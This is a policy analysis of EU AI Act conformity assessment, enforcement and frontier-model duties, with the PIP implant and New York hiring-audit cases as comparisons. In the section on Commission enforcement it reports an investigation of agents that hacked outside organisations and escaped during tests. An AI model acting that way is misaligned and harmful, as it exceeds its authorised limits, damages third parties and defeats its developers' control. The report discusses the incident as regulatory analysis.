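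In practice this should mostly concern biometrics, because the rule for systems built on a company's own model does not cover regulated products, and the other Annex III uses do not need a notified body. An example would be an emotion-recognition service that a developer built on its own general-purpose model.

Notified bodies carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf. A recital describes the Commission as responsible for the assessments, and Article 75(1e) provides that it "shall entrust" the work to these bodies. The provider pays the notified body directly. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately, though the article doesn't specify who would finish the assessment.

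This arrangement comes close to approval, because a notified body that refused would be doing so on behalf of a public authority. It applies only to finished systems and does not require anyone to assess the underlying model before release.

### Whether companies should mark their own work

Under internal control, the company that judges the system also profits from its sale. If the hiring tool's bias test gives a ratio of 0.6, a three-month delay costs the company money immediately, while an applicant may never complain. Outsiders normally won't see the technical file unless an authority requests it. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI has no equivalent of the continuing audits in Annex VII. A company could follow its quality procedures until launch and then neglect them.

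The line between self-assessment and outside assessment also fits poorly with how serious the harm could be. A notified body may examine AI used as a safety component in a gas boiler, but the provider alone assesses software that helps decide whether a family keeps its welfare benefits. Unlike benefits software, boilers already had notified bodies before the AI Act, which explains the difference better than the risks do.

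Outside assessment would not remove the conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised these contracts, and notified bodies for other products have sometimes failed badly. A notified body would also have no legal pass mark for bias. But it could reject a test with only 100 men and 100 women and require 1,000 of each, so the company could no longer dismiss a large gap as chance.

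The best practical argument for internal control is the shortage of assessors. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 systems each took 40 working days to assess. At 220 working days a year, that would be a full year's work for about 900 assessors. With too few assessors, providers would have to wait for certificates, and useful systems might reach the public late. This justifies introducing outside assessment gradually, but it doesn't justify ruling it out permanently. Organisations also have little reason to train assessors for hiring tools while the law creates no demand for outside assessment of them.

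A second defence is that the provider remains legally responsible. Authorities can hold its signed declaration against it, and CE marking does not protect it from product liability claims. However, product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property or data. This gives medical device makers a strong reason to be careful, but their devices often have an outside assessor anyway. It offers little to a rejected job applicant or a family that has lost its benefits, who would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

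The Commission could also change the rule without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III. For example, it could let a company check a hiring tool's technical file itself but require outside audits of the company's quality management. Before extending Annex VII, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Parliament or the Council can block the change.

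There will be little evidence of how well internal control works until authorities have inspected many self-assessed systems, and the duties for those systems begin only in December 2027. The Commission's power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A company that plans to launch a hiring tool when the duties begin can therefore expect to assess it itself.

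## How the check is enforced and how similar checks have worked

A company that assesses its own hiring tool may face no outside examination until employers are using it. From then on, the AI Act relies on the company to monitor the tool and report serious harm, and on public authorities to inspect it, order changes and impose fines. These rules will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so evidence on whether such checks prevent harm must come from other products and places.

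### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still meets the requirements. The company behind the warehouse tool could ask employers every three months how many men and women the tool had shortlisted, and recalculate the ratio between their shortlisting rates. The original Act required the Commission to issue, by February 2026, a binding template for the monitoring plan in the technical file. The Omnibus replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

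The provider must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Osborne Clarke's text gives three deadlines, which run from the day the provider or the deployer learns of the incident.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

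A report is due sooner if the provider has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must warn the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

An incident can be serious even if nobody suffers physical harm. If the hiring tool unlawfully discriminates against women, the company has 15 days to report it, but the 15 days start only when someone notices the discrimination. A company that never asks employers for figures on men and women may never have anything to report, so a careless provider has a reason not to look. The Act's main fine for high-risk systems also doesn't cover late reports, so each member state sets its own penalty for them.

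The AI Act's list of reportable incidents is shorter for the stroke software. Medical device law already requires deaths and injuries to be reported, so the Act adds only breaches of fundamental rights.

### What inspectors can demand and order

Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and the data that the provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. EU product law also lets them inspect premises without warning and obtain samples under a false identity, and the AI Act allows them to do both remotely. For instance, an inspector could pose as an employer and submit identical CVs to a hiring tool under male and female names. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the inspector cannot get information about that model,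 the AI Office can enforce access and must pass on the relevant information within 30 days.

Different authorities inspect different systems. A country's financial supervisor normally inspects a bank's credit-scoring tool, while a data protection authority or a similarly independent body inspects police and migration software. The authorities that already inspect lifts and medical devices normally inspect the AI in them too.

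Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority, which must take complaints into account but doesn't have to open a case for every one. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision. That explanation may be the first thing the applicant learns about the tool. Equality bodies can obtain documents through the authority and, if the documents don't settle the matter, ask the authority to test the tool.

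If an authority finds that a system breaches the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also takes the system back from existing customers or disables it. Retraining a hiring tool could easily take longer, so the company might have to stop selling it in the meantime. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must follow it; otherwise, the Commission decides.

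Authorities can also reclassify a tool whose provider wrongly claimed the exemption for minor tasks, and must fine a provider that did so to avoid its duties. Even if a system meets every requirement, an authority must order changes when it finds that the system still poses a risk. This power could partly make up for the lack of a pass mark for bias, because an authority could object to a selection ratio of 0.6 without showing that the company had broken a numerical limit.

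### The largest possible fine

For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion:

3% × €2,000 million = €60 million

A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million. The authority must consider the number of people affected, the company's cooperation and whether it acted deliberately, so most fines should be well below the maximum.

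For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is *lower*, so a company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined up to €300,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have only just outgrown that category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €3 million, while a company with the same turnover but too many employees to qualify can be fined up to €15 million.

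A small company may lose more from an order to withdraw its product than from a fine. If the hiring tool brings in all of the company's €10 million in annual revenue, three months without sales would cost it €2.5 million, more than eight times the maximum fine.

Authorities can also fine notified bodies that breach certain duties, under the same limits. Each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies, so a city council that misuses a hiring tool might pay nothing. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on the companies it supervises, for example if they ignore an order. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion.

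### How many countries have working authorities

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Commission may start infringement proceedings against countries that fail to do so, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

Sources disagree on how many EU countries have notified their authorities for enforcing the AI Act. *Only 8 of 27 EU Member States Are Ready to Enforce the AI Act* (2026), an article that an AI model wrote for The Machine Herald, reported in April that the Commission's register listed authorities in eight countries. The law firm CMS reports in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all 27 have notified theirs. CMS is the more credible source, and some countries may have notified late.

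Even 2,000 authorities may have little capacity between them. The Future of Life Institute's tracker shows that Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, while Finland divided it among existing bodies, so the total depends largely on how each country organises its government. According to CMS, the German law that would appoint the country's main authority is a draft. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described member states as building their enforcement structures. Most or all countries have probably named their authorities, but nobody has shown how many of these have the staff to examine an AI system.

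### Breast implants that passed the audits

Failed checks are easier to study than successful ones, because a dangerous product kept off the market leaves no victims to count. The best-known failure in Europe involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, about 30,000 women in France received them, and more than 18,000 of them later had the implants removed.

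PIP's file listed an approved silicone gel, but from October 2002 the company secretly filled many implants with a different one. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, carried out 13 checks between 1997 and 2010 and never found a breach. French government inspectors discovered the fraud during a two-day visit in March 2010.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year. The discrepancy was visible in PIP's purchasing records, because the company had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel but had not falsified the figures for the approved one. The auditors checked the purchasing department but missed it. Staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it, as would a question to the supplier.

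A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had already sued TÜV for €40,000. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whose *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from them.

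In 2021 a French appeal court ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women, as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports. Two years later the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault, but sent the question of compensation to another court. The appeal court had contradicted itself by holding TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

TÜV argued that it had no reason to be suspicious, since PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. The French criminal courts also recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. That does not clear TÜV of carelessness, because auditors whom PIP deceived could still have missed an obvious warning.

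The AI Act uses the same basic arrangement for systems that need a notified body, such as the stadium's face recognition. The provider chooses and pays an organisation to examine its file and audit its quality system. Annex VII requires periodic audits but does not mention surprise visits. A dishonest provider could submit one version of its software and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel. However, an inspector can compare two copies of a program more easily than two implants. The comparison mostly does not apply to hiring tools, because they do not involve a notified body.

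### Stricter checks and longer queues

In 2013 the European Commission recommended surprise audits of medical device makers, after noting that there was no established practice for them. A stricter regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires surprise audits and more clinical evidence, and older devices need new certificates to stay on the market.

This led to a long queue. In a survey for the Commission, 51 notified bodies reported that by February 2025 they had received 28,489 applications under the new regulation and issued 12,177 certificates, about 43 for every 100 applications. They had refused only 650 (GMP Compliance, *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*). To certify a quality system and product together, 60% of notified bodies took an average of 13 to 18 months and 29% took 19 to 24 months (IPN, *New EC survey reveals slow progress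 in MDR and IVDR certifications*).

The backlog has since changed, and the Commission's survey has reached its 20th round, with data to 28 February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of availability of medical devices on the EU market* (2026). A separate survey by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, shows that its members' certificates rose from 11,292 to 16,453 during 2025. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* calls this a slowdown because the total had doubled the year before. The number of certificates members issued each year fell slightly, from about 5,600 in 2024 to 5,200 in 2025.

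More assessors would solve only part of the problem, because applications in the Commission's survey spent 58% of the time waiting for the manufacturer. RAPS also cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Patients may therefore have lost some useful devices along with some unsafe ones.

The surveys count certificates and months, not injuries, so they cannot show whether patients are safer. The refusals are also weak evidence that the checks averted danger, since 39% were for incomplete applications and 26% were because the notified body was not designated for that kind of device. But manufacturers may have fixed dangerous faults during assessment, which the refusal figures would not include.

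The stroke software will go through this system, because the same kind of notified body must check it against both laws. If member states begin designating notified bodies for AI in early 2027, as Team-NB expects, a company that applied at once would have about 18 months before the duties begin in August 2028. At the speeds reported in the survey, some new products would miss that date. The hiring tool's provider does not have to wait for a notified body, but its tool also goes without that outside scrutiny.

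### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the closest precedent for the AI Act's rules on hiring tools. An employer that uses software to replace or substantially assist its decisions on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the same kind of selection ratio as in the warehouse example, for race as well as sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

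For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched online for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The sample came largely from companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse staff, for example.

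These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and an employer can decide that its tool does not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach.

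Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the American rule of thumb for discrimination. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and its lawyers may consider a fine under the local law the smaller risk. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

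For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 bias audits they could find. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many audits lacked data on some candidates' race or sex, and including those candidates could have pushed ratios that looked acceptable below 0.8. The researchers needed hundreds of hours to find the audits because the city kept no central register.

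The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, yet 75% of test calls to its hotline by the Comptroller's staff never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

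The AI Act shares two of the law's weaknesses. It sets no pass mark for bias, and it lets companies make the first decision about whether the rules cover them. The EU database will at least show which providers claim the exemption for minor tasks, but null compliance could still arise where a provider believes its tool is outside Annex III. EU authorities can, however, demand documents without waiting for a complaint, and they can impose far larger fines.

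The Act places its main duties on the provider, which can change the tool, whereas New York regulates employers, many of which only rent their tools. New York is stricter, however, in requiring an independent audit and public results, neither of which the Act requires for hiring tools.

### Weak requirements, conflicted assessors or absent enforcement

A requirement is weak if a bad product can meet it. New York's local law has a weak requirement, because an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Better enforcement would have put more reports online but would not have taken any biased tools out of use. PIP, by contrast, broke a clear rule about which gel it could use. The weak requirement in that case was on the auditors, who did not normally have to make surprise visits or look at the records that would have exposed the fraud.

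Conflicts of interest are harder to prove. PIP chose and paid TÜV, which could have lost the contract by being strict. But the 2023 ruling rests on TÜV's carelessness, not on a finding that it favoured PIP. An auditor paid by the state might also have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit. In New York, the auditors' own accounts suggest that some reported poor results. The employers had the stronger conflict of interest, since they decided what to publish.

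New York provides the clearest evidence of absent enforcement. The city's review found one problem, while another review of the same documents found at least 17. If all 17 were real breaches, the city caught about 6% of them. At the same detection rate in Europe, a company that broke the rules and faced a maximum fine of €60 million would expect to pay about €3.5 million on average, and a small company facing a maximum of €300,000 would expect to pay less than €18,000. The PIP case is more mixed. Government inspectors found in two days what the notified body had missed for years, but they arrived more than seven years after the fraud began.

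These explanations call for different remedies, and EU authorities could test which one applies to AI. They could take a random sample of self-assessed hiring tools and have independent experts repeat the bias tests. If the companies' files were false or incomplete, more inspections or outside assessors might help. If the files were accurate and many ratios were still around 0.6, the requirement itself would be too weak. Once standards let providers of biometric systems choose between internal control and a notified body, authorities could also compare the two groups. They would have to allow for the possibility that more careful companies choose the outside check.

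## Why the most capable models need no EU approval before release

The EU's conformity assessment depends on what a finished system is for, or on the product that contains it, while the arguments for global rules mostly concern what a model can do. Hacking is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so being able to attack a company unaided does not make a model high-risk, although a simple program that ranks warehouse applicants is high-risk. If the supplier builds that program on a frontier model, the assessment covers the program's effects on applicants, not whether the model could help a terrorist or break into a hospital's network.

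Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act deal with those dangers by imposing duties on the developer, and the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores those duties. But no notified body examines the model, and no public authority has to approve its release.

### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. Because such abilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

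A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject weak arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

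The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training does. Developers book computing power well in advance, and the Commission's guidelines say they should estimate the total before the main training run. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its release, but Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply.

Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the representative must check that the provider has written the required documentation and met its other duties. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a useful warning, but the provider chooses the representative, and the resignation does not by itself take the model off the market.

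Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

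The article sets no pass mark for models, such as a limit on how much they may help with a biological weapon or how often their safeguards may fail.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and protect their models. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and requires two main documents, a framework for the company and a report on each model.

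The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company defines levels of risk and decides which levels it will accept. A model might reach one of the hacking levels, for example, if it lets a beginner break into a poorly defended corporate network. The framework also sets out when the company will run tests during training, who is responsible for each risk, and when it expects its models to reach the next risk level.

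The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. A company that already has a framework can use it for later models, but must review it at least once a year.

The model report applies the framework to one model. It describes the model's abilities and behaviour, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any outside evaluators' findings. The provider must also explain in it why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. The law firm Kennedys notes that the provider must be able to justify this conclusion, but the provider also decides how much risk is acceptable, much as the maker of a hiring tool chooses its own minimum standard on bias.

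The law firm BCLP writes that signatories must give the AI Office the report before they place a model on the market. The Code, however, lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim version by the release date. In either case, the company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to read the report or respond to it.

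Outside evaluators must normally also test the model. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies must protect the model against criminals, other non-state attackers and disloyal staff, but not against the most capable state hackers. This is realistic, since RAND doubts any company can stop those hackers on its own, but it leaves a serious risk of theft.

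The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report. These are much the same as the deadlines for high-risk systems, plus a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

Under one commitment, a signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable must not continue developing, releasing or using it as planned. It must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. The company itself decides before release whether the risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge that judgement later.

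### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is least clear about a model that a developer uses only internally. Article 55 mentions risks from "development", and the Code covers a model's whole life. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a provider also refers to a developer that markets its model, so a company that never intends to release a model may have no duties for it.

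Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers design its successor could qualify, but a model that a service for customers depends on probably could not.

The Code helps fill the gap when a signatory plans to release a model, because it requires the company to assess risks during development. It probably doesn't cover a separate research model that the company means to keep secret, which is the kind of model that worries supporters of global rules.

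### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the documentation and copyright duties.

Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. According to the news site TechInformed, the company had called it too restrictive, and the early signatories included no Chinese companies. Developers that don't sign lose a ready-made way to show compliance, and the AI Office has to judge whatever method they use instead.

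### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office would usually start by requesting documents or other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. The developer must then give access to the model and, if the Commission requests it, the source code.

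Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine. The maximum fine is the same as for a large company that breaches the high-risk duties, and would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

Small developers do not get the lower maximum that applies to fines for AI systems. Before fining a provider, the Commission must let the provider respond to preliminary findings and must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

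These powers suit a model already on sale. The Commission can question a developer before release, and the threat of an immediate restriction might persuade the developer to wait. But the Act does not clearly let the Commission forbid a first release, and its exclusion for testing before release would help a developer challenge such an order.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He describes the earlier supervision as very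 cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the Euronews report). The published accounts mention no fine, restriction or recall so far.

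The outcome of the investigation may depend on the exclusion for research and testing. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that, because the agents escaped during tests, the exclusion means the Act does not cover the incidents. Their argument is strongest for the internal model that Anthropic never intended to release. It is weaker for any model that was already on the market, since the exclusion covers only testing done before a model goes on the market.

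The Commission might also argue that an attack on a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) keeps within the Act. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accident fits that definition poorly. If the lawyers are right, the Act would cover a developer's mistakes only after the model had gone on sale, even though a test had already harmed outsiders.

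Staffing is another limit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the scientific panel held its first in-person meeting on 23 November. The panel can help, but its alerts only start an assessment, which AI Office staff must still carry out.

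### What the Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over finished systems but no veto over models. When the office supervises a system that a developer built on its own model, the office can now inspect the developer's premises, order the developer to preserve data and make the developer's commitments legally binding. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office can also recover its costs from a company that broke the rules.

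For example, inspectors who visit a developer because of its chatbot may learn a good deal about the model behind it. ChatGPT also falls under the office's supervision because, as Uuk notes, the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. These powers do not apply in the same way to a model that is not yet in any of the developer's products.

### One model from training to release

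Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe. It settles the computing budget on 1 March, so it knows from that day that the model will cross the threshold.

| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office could do |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 March | Notifies the Commission | Request information, but not refuse permission to train |
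| By 12 April | Completes its framework, then shares it within five business days | Question the framework, but not veto it |
| April to June | Trains the model and runs short tests | Little, because the Act mostly excludes development |
| July | Carries out the full risk assessment with outside evaluators | Discuss the results if the developer shares them |
| August | Uses the model internally to write software | Unclear |
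| 1 September | Releases the model and provides a full or interim report | Read the report and request more information |
| By late September | Provides the full report if it was late | Evaluate the model |
| Afterwards | Monitors the model and reports incidents | Request safeguards, a restriction or a recall, and impose a fine |

In July the evaluators find that the model can break into a small company's network. The developer adds a filter that blocks most requests for such help and judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the AI Office learns this only from the report on 1 September and considers the filter too weak, customers will already be using the model while officials ask questions and run their own tests.

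The AI Office had more than five months' notice that the model was coming. The office has no right to see the July results before release and no power to stop the release if they are bad, so more notice would not solve the problem.

### Proposals for real approval

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that frontier models need three things: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators know what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. One option they give for ensuring compliance is for governments to require a licence before a company releases a model, or even before it trains one. They want action this early because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to contain once a model is widely available.

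The EU has since adopted much of this, including notification, a code that stands in for standards, and fines. It has not introduced the licence, which would require developers to apply to an authority that could refuse them, rather than only report to it.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends regulating the most capable models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first file its plans with the FDA, which normally has 30 days to stop the trial. The company then tests the drug on progressively larger groups and applies for approval to sell it. It must supply evidence at each stage, and the FDA can halt the process. Under the institute's proposal, models would be scrutinised throughout their life, and developers would bear the burden of proof.

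For the developer in the example, staged approval might mean one decision before training in April, another before a limited release to vetted customers, and a third before general sale. The regulator would see the July results while it could still refuse approval. It could also let security companies try the model for two months before criminals had access to it.

Aguirre's 2026 call for licences and the worldwide burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues suggest are among the strictest later versions of the idea. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that a drug is a well-defined product, whereas developers keep changing an AI model and other companies build on it. They also note that nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely many of the harms are.

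In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the few large companies that develop frontier AI, identified for example by their research spending, instead of individual models. This addresses internal use better than a licence to release, since the rules would already apply to the company while a model was still in its laboratory. But it does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

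The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She would not have to urge them if the EU required approval before release, because a regulator would then decide whether the tests had succeeded.

### Whether tests are good enough

An approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and testing cannot yet prove that a frontier model is safe. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose evaluators make n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt really had a chance f of succeeding, the probability of seeing no success would be (1 − f)^n. Setting this at 5% gives the highest value of f that the test cannot confidently rule out:

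f ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If criminals made a million similar attempts, up to about 1,000 might work. To rule out a success rate above one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million failed attempts, and even those would reveal little about a trick nobody had thought of.

Drug trials do not prove safety either. They miss rare side effects, and the FDA approves drugs whose benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. The better reply is that tests are far more informative when a model fails them. A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown a dangerous ability, even if its other abilities remain unknown. A regulator could refuse or restrict it on that evidence without claiming that the models it approves are safe.

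This supports a modest form of approval, in which the regulator checks for specific dangers and widens access in steps. It gives less support to requiring proof of safety. No developer could honestly provide such proof, so the requirement would either amount to a ban or encourage regulators to accept weak evidence. Official approval could also make customers less careful.

### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

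A licence costs money to obtain, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Established developers may also help write the standards and then meet them more easily than newcomers. It is reasonable to suspect that licensing serves established developers, since *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Whether only rich companies can train frontier models, as supporters usually argue in reply, depends on the threshold. At the speed used earlier for an H100 chip, 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, the computing bill would be $5.6 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. A licence application that cost $3 million would add more than half to that bill. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $560 million at the same price, it would add about 0.5%.

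A licensing threshold well above 10^25 FLOP would spare many smaller developers, but might miss an efficient model that was just as dangerous. Regulators could instead charge smaller developers lower fees and pay for some of the tests themselves. They could also require licences only for models that show particular abilities in a first, cheaper test. Companies with large legal departments would still have an advantage, but these options make the objection more about how a licence is designed than about licensing itself.

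### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off. If the developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, anyone can download a copy and remove the safeguards. The Commission could still order the developer to take down the official download, but it could not recall the copies.

Recall is therefore a poor substitute for a check before release. In the example, a weak filter on a server would put people at risk until the developer fixed it, but the same mistake in an open-weight model would be permanent. The Act's duties on systemic risk already apply to open-weight models, but the developer still decides whether to publish.

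A developer outside the EU could publish an open-weight model without applying for approval, and Europeans could download it within minutes. Refusing approval to a careful European company would then reduce access to open models without removing the danger. Open-weight models let researchers examine how AI works, let companies process confidential data on their own computers, and give users an alternative to the largest developers.

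A regulator would therefore have to ask how much a release added to what was already available. If anyone could already download an equally dangerous model, refusing approval would achieve little. If the new model were the first that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the EU could make developers under its control delay publishing it, but could not stop another country from allowing its release.

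## What the EU duties cost and why they were postponed

The AI Act's high-risk duties cost companies money well before any authority inspects them. Published estimates for one system run from about €6,000 to €400,000, but all are 2021 forecasts based on early plans for the Act. Nobody can yet measure the real cost of a full assessment, because no provider has had to complete one. A recital of the Omnibus calls the burden heavier than expected but gives no figure.

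### How the Commission reached its estimate

The Commission paid the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate the costs. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) listed the tasks each requirement would create for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated that these tasks would take 343 hours, which at €32 an hour came to about €11,000. Outside data, security tests and extra staff brought the total to €29,277, about 17% of the development cost.

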